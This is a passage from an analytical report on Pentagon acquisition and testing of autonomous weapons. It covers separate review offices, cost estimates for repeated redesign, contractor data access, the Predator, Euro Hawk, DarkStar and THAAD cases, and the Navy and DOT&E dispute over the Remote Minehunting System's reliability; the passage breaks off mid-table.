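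Suppose these reviews take six, eight and ten weeks. They take 24 weeks in sequence or ten in parallel. Suppose also that each office has a one-in-five chance of finding a problem that requires another retraining, after which all three must start again. The chance that a version passes all three is 0.8³, or 0.512, so the program needs about two rounds on average.

| | In sequence | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
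| Time if every office approves | 24 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Average time with possible restarts | about 37 weeks | about 20 weeks |
| Average review work with possible restarts | about 37 office-weeks | about 47 office-weeks |

When the offices review in sequence, an average round lasts 6 + (0.8 × 8) + (0.8² × 10) = 18.8 weeks, because a refusal ends the round before the remaining offices begin work. Dividing by 0.512 gives about 37 weeks. When they review in parallel, each round lasts ten weeks but always uses 24 office-weeks of review. Parallel review is much faster in this example but needs over a quarter more work from reviewers, who are already scarce. Carroll reports that an authorising official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with a handful of staff.

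Both sequential and parallel review take far longer than a two-week software cycle. Developers produce 12 newer versions before sequential reviews end, even without a restart, and five before parallel reviews end. The offices could review only every fifth version, but a fix that narrowly missed one batch would then wait nearly ten weeks for the next and another ten for approval. Three sequential reviews would fit into two weeks only if each took about three working days, but the assessor in Carroll's example needs one to two weeks for the visit alone.

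A program manager will be tempted to decide that an update is too small to need review. Cybersecurity rules require programs to document "significant" changes and possibly resubmit them, but Carroll notes that nobody has defined "significant" precisely. The manager in her hypothetical example can release the update and later defend the judgment that it was not significant, or hold it back while soldiers use a drone with a known fault.

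Faster reviews could still miss a dangerous flaw. An enemy who learns that the model now associates netting with tanks could throw a net over a bus full of civilians to make the drone attack it. The safety engineers have estimated how often the drone would confuse vehicles by accident, the cybersecurity office has checked the supplier and the software, and the regression tests have repeated old cases. All three offices could do their jobs properly and approve the drone without anyone having tested it against this deception.

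### What separate reviews miss

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked in the Pentagon's own digital and AI office, describe much the same gap. They write in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that the Pentagon's performance, safety, cybersecurity and ethics reviews "traditionally operate in isolation". In their example, a security team looks for familiar software flaws but never tests the AI with misleading images, while a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable without realising that such images could make the robot move dangerously.

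Differences in terminology make separate approvals harder. Safety engineers discuss hazards and mishaps, security specialists discuss threats and exploits, and lawyers ask about compliance with directives. Kapusta and colleagues add that developers may repeat tests or write slightly different reports on the same system for different offices. These are informed judgements, without data on how often the duplication happens or what it costs.

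*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2018) gives evidence that a weapon can satisfy security rules and still be easy to attack. It reviews cybersecurity tests from 2012 to 2017, in which testers found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the major weapon systems that went through operational testing while still in development. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One system properly limited what each user could do but left internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and get round the limits.

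Program officials told GAO they believed their systems were secure, and they discounted some test results as unrealistic. One test report showed that a program had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment. Its officials said they had identified a solution but blamed contractor error for the failure to implement it. GAO's review did not cover every weapon and was not about autonomy. It probably understated the problem, since the testers often had little time and worked under restrictions that a real attacker would ignore.

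The Pentagon has since written much new policy. In February 2026 it issued a manual on cybersecurity testing during development, according to CSIAC, and a national policy from March 2025 sets minimum protections for unmanned systems. The September 2026 software instruction requires testers to repeatedly attack running software and the tools that build it. Programs must also record each finding and track it until they fix it, which directly addresses the case of the 20 vulnerabilities.

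Contracts have been slower to change. Carroll cites a 2021 GAO review in which three of five weapon programs had left cybersecurity process requirements out of their contracts at award. Some contracts only required the company to comply with the Risk Management Framework, and contractors complained that they could not tell from this what the government wanted. By then, Congress had ordered the military to include software security criteria in its requests for bids. Carroll argues that such criteria help little while it is hard to find out what authorising officials expect.

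### The Predator video feeds

The Predator drone shows how long a known weakness can last. The Air Force had put the drone, which was remotely piloted rather than autonomous, into use despite an unfavourable operational test. In December 2009 Gorman, Dreazen and Cole reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that militants in Iraq had used $26 software to intercept its live video, which was unencrypted. American troops had found recordings of the video on a captured militant's laptop a year earlier. There was no evidence that militants had taken control of a drone.

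US officials had known about the weakness since the Bosnia campaign of the 1990s. In 2002 a British satellite enthusiast told journalists that he could watch live surveillance video from American aircraft over the Balkans. In 2004 officers working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff discussed the danger that Russia or China might intercept and doctor drone video.

The *Journal* reported several reasons for leaving the link unencrypted. Encryption would have raised the price and delayed the aircraft, and some of the manufacturer's communications equipment was proprietary and did not work easily with common encryption. Some officials feared that encrypted video would be harder to share quickly with American units and allies. The Pentagon had also assumed that local enemies would not know how to exploit the weakness, which may have been fair in Bosnia but depended on what receivers and software people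 could buy. Fixing the fleet was slow even after the story broke. In October 2012 Shachtman and Axe reported in *Wired* that more than half of the Predators and their larger successors, the Reapers, still lacked secure video.

This case only partly supports Tate's argument. Officials gave up some security in favour of cost, schedule and ease of use, then failed to revisit that decision when the threat changed. Public accounts do not show which office accepted the risk or whether safety and test officials had a say, so there is little basis for blaming the delay on separate approvals. A single office focused mainly on delivery might have made the same choice.

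### Would shared evidence weaken the right to refuse?

The Pentagon has a good reason to keep these approvals separate. Carroll explains that the military placed cybersecurity authority outside the acquisition chain so that cost and schedule would not override security. Program managers earn credit for delivering equipment on time, but few people notice when security measures prevent an attack. Authorisation is the cybersecurity official's only real leverage. If a program manager could privately weigh a drone's security against its delivery date, people outside the program might never learn what the manager had given up.

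A single dependability office would still need separate experts because the work requires different specialist skills. Someone who can judge whether a warhead will explode in a fire may know nothing about data poisoning. Carroll thinks that people who combine threat knowledge, software expertise and an understanding of the mission are rare, and that staffing at scale with them is nearly impossible.

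These arguments support separate decisions more strongly than separate evidence. The new software instruction already lets developmental and operational testers gather data at the same test but requires them to evaluate it separately. Similarly, the safety board and the cybersecurity office could both use the results of one camouflage-net trial of the retrained drone and still reach different conclusions.

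Sharing evidence carries risks. If the common data include no nets, every office will miss a problem that separate tests might have caught by luck. The program office would probably assemble much of the evidence, and it has an interest in a good result. Letting officials use shared evidence is also different from requiring them to accept it. Carroll wants a "presumption of adequacy" for systems that another official has already authorised, with exceptions for high-risk platforms and missions. That seems sensible for office software. For the drone, even complete build records and security scans would contain nothing about the nets, so an official would need the freedom to ask for more.

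Political pressure may be a more immediate threat to refusals. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 5 November in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a Pentagon task force. Delay can be deadly. A former intelligence officer quoted by Carroll believed that civilians had died because of software problems whose fixes were awaiting authorisation. But under the memo a refusal is recorded at once, while a bad approval may go unnoticed until there is an accident.

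Shared evidence could help an official refuse approval under that kind of pressure. A safety engineer who suspects that the retrained model confuses netted vehicles can make a stronger case with the security team's attack results. Whether the evidence helps depends largely on who makes the final decision, which Kapusta and colleagues leave to each program. A program that adopted their framework could keep three officials who can each refuse, or it could give the combined evidence to one manager who has a deadline to meet.

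## Schedules, contracts and authority that assume a finished design

A program manager's deadline comes from the baseline that officials approve at Milestone B. Planners draw up that baseline assuming that the design is nearly settled and that later tests will mostly confirm it. Later tests of an autonomous system will often show that the design has to change, and by then the program has promised a price and a delivery date.

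### Experiments after Milestone B

Tate and Sparrow contrast autonomy with bridge building. Engineers who know the traffic, the ground, the current and the wind can calculate how much load a bridge will carry before anyone builds it. After that, they only need to check that the builders used the right materials and measurements. But a drone designer has to build the software, try it and change it.

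Suppose the drone's prototype avoids trees and poles in open country, and the decision authority accepts this as mature technology and approves Milestone B. A year later, on its first flights between tall buildings, the drone loses track of its position. The engineers must find out whether the fault lies in a sensor, the training data or the route planner. Even a correct diagnosis may leave several possible repairs. Tate and Sparrow point out that reasoning software can draw wrong conclusions from the picture that perception software builds, even when both work as specified. Engineers then have to experiment with changes to one or the other, or add a monitor.

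Tate and Sparrow judge that engineering, developmental testing and project management after Milestone B are poorly equipped for work whose end date depends on what people discover. A manager in this position can either ask for more time and money and miss the baseline, or shorten the remaining tests.

Delaying Milestone B until the drone behaves well would help with faults that a prototype can reveal, but some faults cannot appear until the contractor completes the airframe and sensors, which happens only after Milestone B. Software developers want representative hardware to test on, hardware developers want representative software, and both need to know what soldiers and the machine will each do. Tate and Sparrow also expect experiments to continue after the military fields the system, and no date for Milestone B would allow for those.

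### Cost estimates for work that repeats

Cost estimators usually start from a list of tasks, put them in order and give each a duration and a price. According to Tate and Sparrow, this works very well for routine construction and quite well for a new system that resembles older ones. It works badly when nobody knows how many times a task will recur. Estimators allow for cycles of testing and fixing that confirm the contractor built the design correctly, but not for cycles in which a test leads engineers to change the design itself or the way soldiers use it.

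If the drone's navigation needed a repair, each attempt might take four months: one to test, one to diagnose and two to redesign and retrain. An estimator who listed the repair as a single task would schedule four months. But if each attempt had a one-in-three chance of success, the repair would take an average of three attempts, or 12 months.

A schedule with room for the average of three attempts would still slip in about three programs out of ten, because the chance that all three fail is (2/3)³, or about 30%. About 9% of programs would fail six times and need more than two years. If the team costs $5 million a month, the same repair could cost $20 million or well over $120 million. In practice, engineers learn from failed attempts, which improves the odds, but a change that fixes one fault can also cause another.

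Tate and Sparrow predict that standard estimates for autonomous systems will always be too low. That is a strong claim to make before many such programs existed, but the direction of the error follows from the method, because a list that leaves out repeated work can only understate the cost. The error could affect which system the military buys. Officials compare alternatives by cost, schedule and effectiveness before a program starts, and an autonomous drone whose estimate left out redesign cycles would look too cheap beside a remotely piloted one.

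The concept of operations adds to the uncertainty. A drone that needs its own operator is a different purchase from a group of ten that share one, and the Army may have to experiment before it knows which is possible. Tate and Sparrow therefore want estimators to update their figures throughout development. Pentagon guidance also encourages this, but Tate and Sparrow report strong political and organisational incentives to avoid it.

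### "Production representative" software

Operational testers want to test what soldiers will receive, so a system normally has to be "production representative" before they test it. Tate and Sparrow found that the working definitions of this term referred to tooling and production lines. If the same factory uses the same tools to make the test aircraft and the delivered aircraft, results from one should apply to the other.

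The Air Force's T-7A Red Hawk, a two-seat training jet from Boeing, has a human pilot and is not an autonomous system, but it shows why testers insist on aircraft that represent the production design. *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*, from the operational test office (DOT&E), explains that the office will exclude data from Boeing's prototypes from its final evaluation because they differ substantially from the five aircraft that Boeing built for the engineering phase. When the production decision slipped from December 2023 to early 2026, the Air Force ordered four more aircraft in production-representative form. The prototype flights still helped engineers find problems, and the office planned to use developmental data in an interim report.

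The same factory can, however, load differently trained software onto identical drones. Tate and Sparrow conclude that the training data must also be production representative in some sense, but they don't specify what sense. If the program freezes the software for a six-month operational test, testers get a stable system, but soldiers may have to wait for fixes that already exist. If developers keep updating the software, the first and last missions of the test will use different versions.

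A program could freeze one version for the test and check later versions against recordings of the same missions. Tate and Sparrow expect operational testers to need more instruments and larger archives for this. Planners would have to pay for both well before the test, when they still expect only one test.

Testers of an autonomous drone would have to decide how big the test should be. Tate and Sparrow explain that air-combat testers usually fly one aircraft against one, two against two and two against four, and that testers of a ground vehicle might use one scenario for major combat and another for stability operations. Nobody has an equivalent short list for a highly autonomous system. If the drone does something unexpected, the testers may have the wrong instruments or be unable to continue safely. A fixed test period at the end of the program could then pass without establishing whether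 the drone is effective.

### Operators and training outside the manager's control

Some faults in an autonomous system have remedies that the program manager cannot order. Suppose tests show that operators take 12 seconds to respond when a drone hands over control in strong wind, but the drone can fly safely for only 8 seconds while it waits. The contractor could make the drone hand over earlier, the Army could train operators to watch for signs of trouble, or commanders could assign fewer drones to each operator. The program manager can order the first change through the contract, but the other two depend on the people who decide how the Army trains and fights.

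Tate and Sparrow stress that training and the concept of operations are equally outside a manager's traditional authority, although both are essential to designing a system that works with people. They compare the manager's position to that of a program whose design depends on decisions in a separate program. The military has some experience with such dependencies, but Tate and Sparrow found no administrative process for managing a design's dependence on training and the concept of operations.

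The manager's easiest choice is to treat every fault as a software fault. In the example, an earlier handover might make the drone request help so often that operators begin to ignore it. Testers would discover this only by working with real operators, whom Tate and Sparrow want involved far earlier and more often than usual. Giving the manager authority over training might not be right either, because the Army must train the same soldiers to use equipment from many programs. A workable arrangement would at least need someone who can choose between changing the software and changing the training while the contractor can still do either.

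### Access to the contractor's software and data

To learn why the drone lost its position, testers need instruments that record what its software is doing. The Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomy lists this "cognitive instrumentation" among its test methods, but does not oblige contractors to allow it. Tate and Sparrow warn that a vendor may regard such instrumentation as an attempt to obtain intellectual property that the government did not pay for.

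Companies have a commercial reason to guard the details of their designs. According to Breaking Defense's *‘High risk’ sustainment* (2026), maintenance and support are typically the most lucrative part of a long weapons deal, and firms invest their own money in technology hoping to earn it back during that phase. Disclosing design details may help the government or a competitor take over that work.

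Writing the necessary access into the contract is difficult. Andrew Hunter, the Air Force's acquisition chief under the Biden administration, told Breaking Defense that the parties agree on data rights when parts of the design may still be changing. They therefore cannot specify exactly which data the government will need. Much of the critical data also belongs to suppliers, so the main contractor has to ask them for it. For the drone, the missing item might be a record of the confidence score that a subcontractor's camera software gave each object it detected, which nobody would know to request until a test showed that it mattered.

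GAO found that the acquisition strategy for the T-7A aircraft, the program manager's plan for the whole purchase, did not describe testers' timely access to Boeing's test data or digital model of the aircraft. Air Force test officials told GAO that testers depend on acquisition officials to obtain models and data through the contract, and that this had taken an extra year of negotiations in some instances, though GAO does not say how many. Army test officials said they are not always involved early enough to get their data needs into the contract, so they have to go through the program manager later.

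The Air Force and Boeing also had a better-known dispute over maintenance data for the T-7A. In an August 2025 presentation seen by Breaking Defense, the Air Force accused Boeing of failing to pass the requirement for technical data on to its suppliers. In March 2026 another internal presentation rated the aircraft's long-term maintenance "high risk", partly because of missing data. Rodney Stevens, the Air Force executive in charge of training aircraft, conceded that the government could have been more specific in the 2018 contract. The Air Force chose to cooperate with Boeing instead of going to court, and it may have to pay more for the data.

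The dispute concerns repair data, so it is not direct evidence about testing, but it shows how little leverage a buyer has once it depends on one company. A contract lawyer told Breaking Defense that the government can alter payments or mark a company down in future competitions, but that poor marks achieve little when there are few suppliers. Problems within the government can also limit access to data. GAO reviewed the operational test office after its staff cuts and found that a stoppage on a support contract had disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

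Testers may not even know which components contain neural networks. A contractor could deliver the drone with a small one inside what everyone thinks is an ordinary altitude sensor. The testers would check a few heights and assume that the readings between them were sound, as they would be with an ordinary sensor.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the term "hidden AI" for systems like this. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), by Josh Wallin, recommends that acquisition officials write contracts that require contractors to disclose their design techniques and engineering practices, and to identify which parts of a system use AI in ways that raise new problems for testing or maintenance.

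CNAS recommends that the Pentagon draw up a list of troublesome characteristics to identify these systems, rather than rely on a general definition of AI or on reports from vendors and program offices. The list, which resembles Tate's list of features that make behaviour hard to predict, would also spare familiar automation needless scrutiny. The report also recommends that operators work with developers early, and that program offices revise their performance measures with testers and operators as the system develops. A good score for a camera module, for instance, may not mean that the drone completes more missions.

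Testers would learn from disclosure that the drone's altitude sensor contains a neural network, but they would still need the right to record what the network does. The contract would also have to specify who may see the recordings. A company might agree to let government testers use them to assess the drone, provided the testers could not pass them to a competitor. Such terms would cost less to negotiate before the award, while companies are still competing for the work.

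### GAO's review of testing policy

The T-7A finding comes from GAO's December 2025 review, the broadest recent check on whether Pentagon rules support repeated testing. Starting in August 2023, GAO compared the test policies of the department, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force with practices it had earlier identified at leading companies. These companies develop a product in cycles until a version is useful enough to release, then keep improving it. GAO also visited one test organisation in each of the three military departments and read the plans of eight programs.

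Two of the terms in the review need explaining. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a product that changes as new data arrive from the real one. A digital thread is a shared source of current information that connects everyone who works on the product. Most of the gaps that GAO found were in the major and middle-tier pathways:

| Leading practice | What department-wide test policy provided |
|---|---|
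| Involve testers in early decisions | A role in the acquisition strategy for operational testers in every pathway, but for developmental testers only in the software and middle-tier pathways |
| Test in repeated cycles | A requirement in the software pathway only, although every pathway must repeat cybersecurity tests |
| Use digital twins and threads | A duty to consider digital twins for some software programs, with no requirement to use them in other pathways |
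| Gather user feedback throughout | General support in the urgent pathway, with no similar language for major or middle-tier programs |

The services' own policies added little. The Army's dated from 2018, before the present pathways existed.

The eight programs were the T-7A, the F-35 fighter and a sensor upgrade for the F-22 fighter; the Army's augmented-vision system for soldiers, its XM30 combat vehicle and its future assault aircraft; and the Navy's Ford-class aircraft carrier and a landing craft. Officials from nearly half of them told GAO they had not asked testers for input on the acquisition strategy. Some programs formed their joint test team only after they had written the strategy.

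GAO warns that the eight programs it reviewed cannot represent the whole Pentagon, and none of them is a simple test of autonomy. But GAO favoured programs that seemed likely to use modern design tools or test methods. If even these did not plan to use digital twins for repeated testing, ordinary programs probably did not either.

Engineers may also follow a practice that a policy omits, and involving testers early does not guarantee that anyone acts on their advice. Air Force operational testers gave feedback on the T-7A throughout Boeing's early design work. They had made 41 recommendations by the 2024 fiscal year, and DOT&E reported a year later that 37 remained open.

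GAO made 13 recommendations. In most of them, it asked the Pentagon and the services to give testers a say in acquisition strategies, plan repeated tests with digital models and set up agreements for continuous user feedback. The Pentagon accepted seven and partly accepted five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, saying it already had a policy directing programs to work with fleet operators. GAO replied that this was weaker than an agreement setting out how users will give feedback during testing.

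The Pentagon's research and engineering office and the Navy also complained that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO clarified that the delays had several causes, including technical problems that programs discovered late. Tests that reveal such problems late in a schedule did not cause them. The Pentagon asked for an estimate of what the changes would cost or save. GAO agreed that officials should weigh the costs but gave no figure, so the financial case for its recommendations is incomplete.

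The official response also shows divided authority. The Pentagon's test offices agreed that testers should help write acquisition strategies, but said that test policy could not require this until the acquisition office changed its own policy. The Navy preferred to wait for the department. GAO listed all 13 recommendations as open in March 2026. The test offices planned to revise their policies by the end of 2026, the Army and the Navy planned most of their changes for the end of 2027, and the acquisition office expected to finish by January 2028. A drone program starting today could write its acquisition strategy and sign its first contracts before all these rules are in place.

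Defense Secretary Hegseth's November 2025 acquisition reform came too late for GAO to assess in the review. The reform calls for an adaptable approach to testing and less test oversight. In June 2026, GAO still found that acquisition policies did not treat iterative development as a founding principle for all weapon programs.

### Euro Hawk and late certification

Germany's Euro Hawk project shows the risk of leaving a difficult approval until late in a program. Euro Hawk was an unmanned, high-flying reconnaissance aircraft based on the American Global Hawk, with a German system called ISIS for intercepting radio and radar signals. Germany bought one prototype and intended to buy production aircraft later. The production aircraft needed type certification, which is the authorities' approval of the design as airworthy.

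The aircraft had no anti-collision system to protect other air traffic, and DefenceTalk (2014) reported that it was therefore unlikely to receive permission to fly in German airspace. On a crewed aircraft, the pilot helps to avoid collisions, so this is one of the tasks that the designer of an uncrewed aircraft has to take over. Otherwise the case concerns airworthiness and has little to do with learned software.

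German officials knew of the problem well before the defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, stopped the project in May 2013. In the Bundestag's *Fragen gemäß Nummer 15 der Richtlinien für die Fragestunde* (2013), a list of questions to the government from members of parliament, the opposition member Bettina Hagedorn said the realisation that regular certification would be a problem came at the end of 2011.

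A parliamentary inquiry examined the delay that summer. Angelika Bauch, an auditor, testified that "project controls did not work" and that the ministry should have reassessed the project in 2011 (Shephard Media, *Inquiry investigates Euro Hawk failures*). De Maizière told the inquiry that he had not known the scale of the problems but admitted receiving written information about certification (Shephard Media, *De Maiziere defends Euro Hawk position*).

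Joachim Spatz, who represented the Free Democrats on the inquiry, said in a party statement, *Euro Hawk*, that planners had accepted from the outset the risk of ending up with one working aircraft and no affordable way to certify the rest. He said they had also underestimated how likely the United States was to keep changing the Global Hawk. American partners could not produce some of the documents that German certification required, and were not allowed to release others. Spatz's party was in the government, so it had an interest in blaming earlier decisions. But his account of the documents matches what happened with the T-7A, whose buyer also discovered late that it had no assured access to evidence about its own aircraft.

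A later Bundestag paper breaks down the spending of about €562 million into about €261 million for the aircraft, €249 million for developing ISIS and €52 million for testing it. Some of this may not have been wasted, because the ministry hoped to use ISIS on another aircraft. The Bundestag's *Beschaffung der hochfliegenden Spionagedrohne Triton durch die Bundeswehr* puts the loss on the aircraft alone at more than €600 million. This figure is hard to reconcile with the breakdown and may include other parts of the project. DefenceTalk reported that by 2014 trials of four alternatives were €200 million over their €613 million budget, and that the head of the German armed forces would not rule out reviving Euro Hawk.

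Cancellation also avoided the cost of certifying the aircraft, which the first estimates put at several hundred million euros. Because Germany had bought a single prototype first, it could stop before paying for a fleet, and it did so about a year and a half after the certification problem became known. These figures don't show how much an earlier decision would have saved, but officials could have asked in the first year which documents the certifiers would need and whether the Americans would release them.

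### What fixed milestones protect

Defenders of fixed milestones can reply that the milestones exist because programs have so often promised too much. A company paid for cycle after cycle with no agreed end has little reason to finish, and officials can describe any failure as a learning experience. A baseline lets Congress compare a program's actual cost with its planned cost. The US Nunn-McCurdy law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when a major program's unit cost exceeds its baseline by set percentages. *Defense Monitor* (2025), published by the government watchdog group POGO, describes the group's campaign to strengthen that law so that Congress learns of overruns sooner and has more control over what follows.

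There is evidence that skipping the gate does harm. GAO's 2026 annual assessment found that some middle-tier programs had begun with immature technologies, which made it harder for them to move to the next stage on time. GAO's 2023 report *Advanced Pilot Trainer* found that Boeing had begun manufacturing T-7A aircraft without a delivery order or government oversight. When aircraft are built early, tests may later require changes to them. DOT&E expects developmental testing of the T-7A to continue until late 2027 and says most of the remaining government tests could lead to further software or flight control changes. The Air Force approved production in 2026, in phases that it says will limit this risk.

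GAO supports both gates and repeated testing, which are compatible if officials decide separately whether to keep experimenting and whether to buy in quantity. The Army could pay for the drone's software in four-month cycles while it delays a large order for airframes. Each cycle would end with a version that government testers have flown, and the decision authority would then choose whether to pay for another cycle. In the earlier example, a failed cycle would cost $20 million but would not leave the Army with a fleet to rebuild.

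Such a contract would need to keep the features that make milestones useful to the public. Congress would need a ceiling on total spending and a record of the original estimate, because a program that resets its baseline every four months can never exceed that baseline by much. Testers outside the program would need to judge each version against measures the program manager cannot relax alone. The safety and cybersecurity authorities would need to state early what evidence they will accept, so that the program does not spend six cycles improving a drone it cannot get certified.

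At the end of every cycle, the government would also need to receive the software, training data and test records, along with the right to use them. If the contractor kept all of these, the Army could refuse to pay for a seventh cycle, but it would have to start again from the first cycle with any other contractor.

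## Why program offices and testers respond differently to bad results

The Army would need a program manager who wanted to learn about bad test results early, even if it owned every record of its drone's test flights. But the way weapon programs are funded gives managers reasons to put off learning about them. GAO's *A More Constructive Test Approach Is Key to Better Weapon System Outcomes* (2000) explains those reasons by comparing military testing with testing at successful companies.

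GAO's auditors visited AT&T, Boeing, DuPont, General Electric's aircraft engine business and Intel. They also studied four weapon programs in detail: the THAAD missile defence system, the DarkStar reconnaissance drone, the SLAM-ER missile and the F-22 fighter. GAO chose the companies for their good records, and the companies withheld some commercially sensitive details. The comparison can therefore show how good testing works, but not that companies in general test better than the military.

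### How programs come to postpone hard tests

A new weapon program competes with others for approval. It does better if it promises much higher performance than its rivals at a price that fits the available budget, and cost estimates at that stage are uncertain enough to be pushed down. Fifteen years after the comparison, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* still described underestimating time and money by 20 to 50% as not unusual.

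An approved program must still win funding in every budget cycle, and a failed test gives opponents a reason to cut it. Until the test takes place, they have no such result to cite, and the program's sponsors can keep quoting projected performance. GAO concluded that a program can look better when little is known about a key technology than when that technology has a known problem.

Suppose the drone's manager can test it between tall buildings this year or in two years. There is a 40% chance that the test will reveal a serious fault, which would cost $10 million to fix now or $60 million once the contractor has built more aircraft. Testing now saves the public $20 million on average. But if a failure just before the budget vote creates a 50% chance of cancellation, testing now also carries a 20% risk of losing the program this year. A manager who believes that soldiers need the drone could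 decide to wait.

These figures are invented, but DarkStar's managers made similar choices. The Pentagon gave them two years and $106 million to show that the uncrewed aircraft was useful, and they told GAO that these limits led them to overrule test officials. To save money, they did without an "iron bird", a ground replica of the aircraft's hydraulics and mechanical parts. The first flight revealed problems with braking and flight dynamics. The team flew again without resolving them, and the aircraft crashed. The Pentagon then funded a redesign. By the time it cancelled DarkStar in February 1999, the program had cost $212 million and lasted almost five years, and nobody had established whether the aircraft was useful.

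The companies tried to avoid what one of them called "late-cycle churn", the scramble to fix a serious problem found late in development. GAO identified three levels of maturity that they all checked:

- The parts work individually.
- The parts work together in a controlled setting, such as a laboratory.
- The parts work together in a realistic setting.

They reached the first two levels early, so fewer problems remained for realistic trials to find. Boeing had delivered its 747-400 airliner late and assigned 300 engineers to fix problems that testing had missed. For the 777, it linked more than 60 laboratories and ran the real avionics, electrical system and cockpit controls through simulated flights. Flight tests then found few new problems.

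THAAD's managers, who had an early fielding date to meet, left much of this work to the flight tests. The contractor shipped many components without thorough ground testing, and eight flight tests in a row failed. Fairly standard prelaunch checks could have caught the software fault that caused one failure. Engineers also struggled to diagnose the failures because the missile sat in a canister with nowhere to attach instruments. The initial version took more than eight years and $4.2 billion, against a plan of just under five years and $2.5 billion.

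Running many tests does not help if the program chooses easy ones. The SLAM-ER missile team ran over 6,000 tests but left out known problems with the missile's predecessor. Expert crews worked around faults, and before one test the ground crew heated the target area to help the missile's heat-sensing seeker. When the Navy's own users fired the missile in realistic conditions, only 5 of 11 shots succeeded. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, has also complained that many programs enter operational testing with significant problems that were found in earlier tests.

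Companies had learned to look for problems early because finding them late was expensive. Intel spent about $500 million replacing flawed Pentium chips, then more than tripled its validation staff and let them, not the designers, judge whether a design was ready to become a prototype. DuPont stopped calling a test a failure when the product fell short, and used the word only for tests that produced no useful information. Companies found it easier to be open about bad results because they committed to funding a product's whole development when they approved it, so one bad result did not threaten its funding.

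The Pentagon cannot simply copy this guaranteed funding, because Congress votes on public money every year and needs to be able to stop a bad program. Guaranteed funding would remove that check along with program offices' fear of losing money over bad test results. GAO first recommended keeping major tests and major funding decisions in separate budget years. The Pentagon objected that this would delay weapons and raise costs, and GAO settled for asking that programs demonstrate a specified level of maturity before major approvals.

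The incentives look much the same 25 years later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes programs that pass early reviews on optimistic assumptions while keeping up the appearance of being on track. Officials hurry to award contracts and commit funds to keep the money from going to another program, and too often they judge success by how much they have spent. In one example, the Army bought nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets that did not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage. GAO's December 2025 review of test policy found that most programs were not required to test early and repeatedly. The 2026 report draws mainly on GAO's earlier work, so it does not independently confirm it, and it does not measure how often managers postpone tests.

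### Meeting a threshold or trying to break the system

Managers and testers can also disagree about what a test is for. Suppose the Army requires its drone to average at least 75 hours between serious failures. If failures happen at random at a constant rate, the shortest test that can support this claim with 80% confidence is about 121 hours without a failure (75 × ln 5). If the drone averages 300 hours between failures in calm air but only 25 in strong wind, it would pass about two-thirds of such tests in calm air and fewer than one in a hundred in strong wind. A manager who tested only in calm air could run enough hours, report them honestly and still pass a drone that soldiers could not rely on in strong wind.

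Tate and Sparrow say that current practice is to do the least testing that can support the conclusion that a system has met a threshold. Their alternative draws on the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who argued that a counterexample can refute a general theory but no number of confirmations can prove it. A theory becomes more trustworthy by surviving serious attempts to refute it. Tate and Sparrow would likewise call a system dependable to the extent that people have tried as hard as possible to show that it is not, and have failed.

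Threshold testing rewards a manager for choosing easy conditions, and a tester who finds a failure spoils the result. Under the Popperian approach, finding failures is the tester's job. The team would fly the drone in strong wind, then in wind with poor light, then with a jammer running, to find which combinations of conditions make it fail. Flying without failure in calm air would earn little credit. AT&T took a similar approach, which it called "break it big early".

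Threshold tests have the advantages of a known length and price, and their results are easy to compare with a requirement. Testing in which a team tries "as hard as possible" to make a system fail has no clear end point. Tate and Sparrow accept that its length and scope would be unpredictable, and a manager with a fixed baseline could hardly plan for that. The results also depend on the testers' skill, and they do not show how often failures will occur in ordinary use, since a good team might find ten ways to crash a drone that are all extremely rare. The Army could address these problems by paying an outside team to attack the system for a fixed period and separately measuring the failure rate in conditions that match expected use.

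Both approaches depend on an agreed definition of failure, but the Navy and the operational test office could not agree on one for an uncrewed minehunting craft.

### The Remote Minehunting System

The Navy started the Remote Minehunting System in 1993 to keep ships and sailors out of minefields. Its diesel-powered vehicle, weighing about seven tons, would leave a Littoral Combat Ship, travel mostly below the surface and tow a sonar. It could search by itself beyond the horizon, but had to be within line-of-sight radio range of the ship to identify mines on the seabed.

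The Navy suspended an operational test of the Remote Mine-hunting System in June 2007 and cancelled another planned for September 2008 because the system was too unreliable, according to DOT&E's *AN/WLD-1(V)1 Remote Mine-hunting System (RMS)*. In a 2011 briefing published by NDIA, a defence industry association, the program conceded that the original design had lacked sound systems engineering.

In 2010 the program's costs breached the Nunn-McCurdy limits. The average cost of a vehicle, including development, had roughly doubled since 2006 to $27 million, and the Navy had halved its planned production. The Pentagon let the program continue on the condition that the vehicle average at least 75 hours between operational mission failures, which are roughly breakdowns serious enough to stop it from doing its job.

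The Navy planned three rounds of improvements. In the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2014), the program office reported that after the second round the system averaged 213.7 hours between failures over 855 hours of operation, which implies four failures. The office decided that the third round was unnecessary and spent the savings on fitting the system to its ship. In further trials that autumn, it counted two failures in 385 hours, an average of one every 192.5 hours.

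DOT&E calculated 31.3 hours from the same autumn trials. Its *FY15 Navy Programs* gives two reasons for the difference. The Navy had counted time that operators spent analysing data after a mission, when the vehicle was out of the water and not running. It had also left out several failures that prevented missions from continuing. DOT&E's own count could have been stricter, because it included only failures that the ship's crew could not repair without outside help.

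The two choices multiply each other's effect because the average is hours divided by failures. If only 250 of the 385 hours were real operating time and there were eight failures instead of two, the average would fall from 192.5 hours to about 31. These counts are only an illustration, but they show how modest disagreements about individual log entries can produce a sixfold difference.

Chance matters much less here. The vehicle passed under the Navy's rules but clearly failed under DOT&E's. On the Navy's counts, the autumn trials alone give a very wide 80% confidence interval of about 72 to 724 hours, calculated with the method DOT&E uses for its published intervals. Adding the earlier 855 hours and four failures raises the lower limit to about 118 hours, well above the requirement.

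| Vehicle version and trials | Navy estimate | DOT&E estimate |
|---|---|---|
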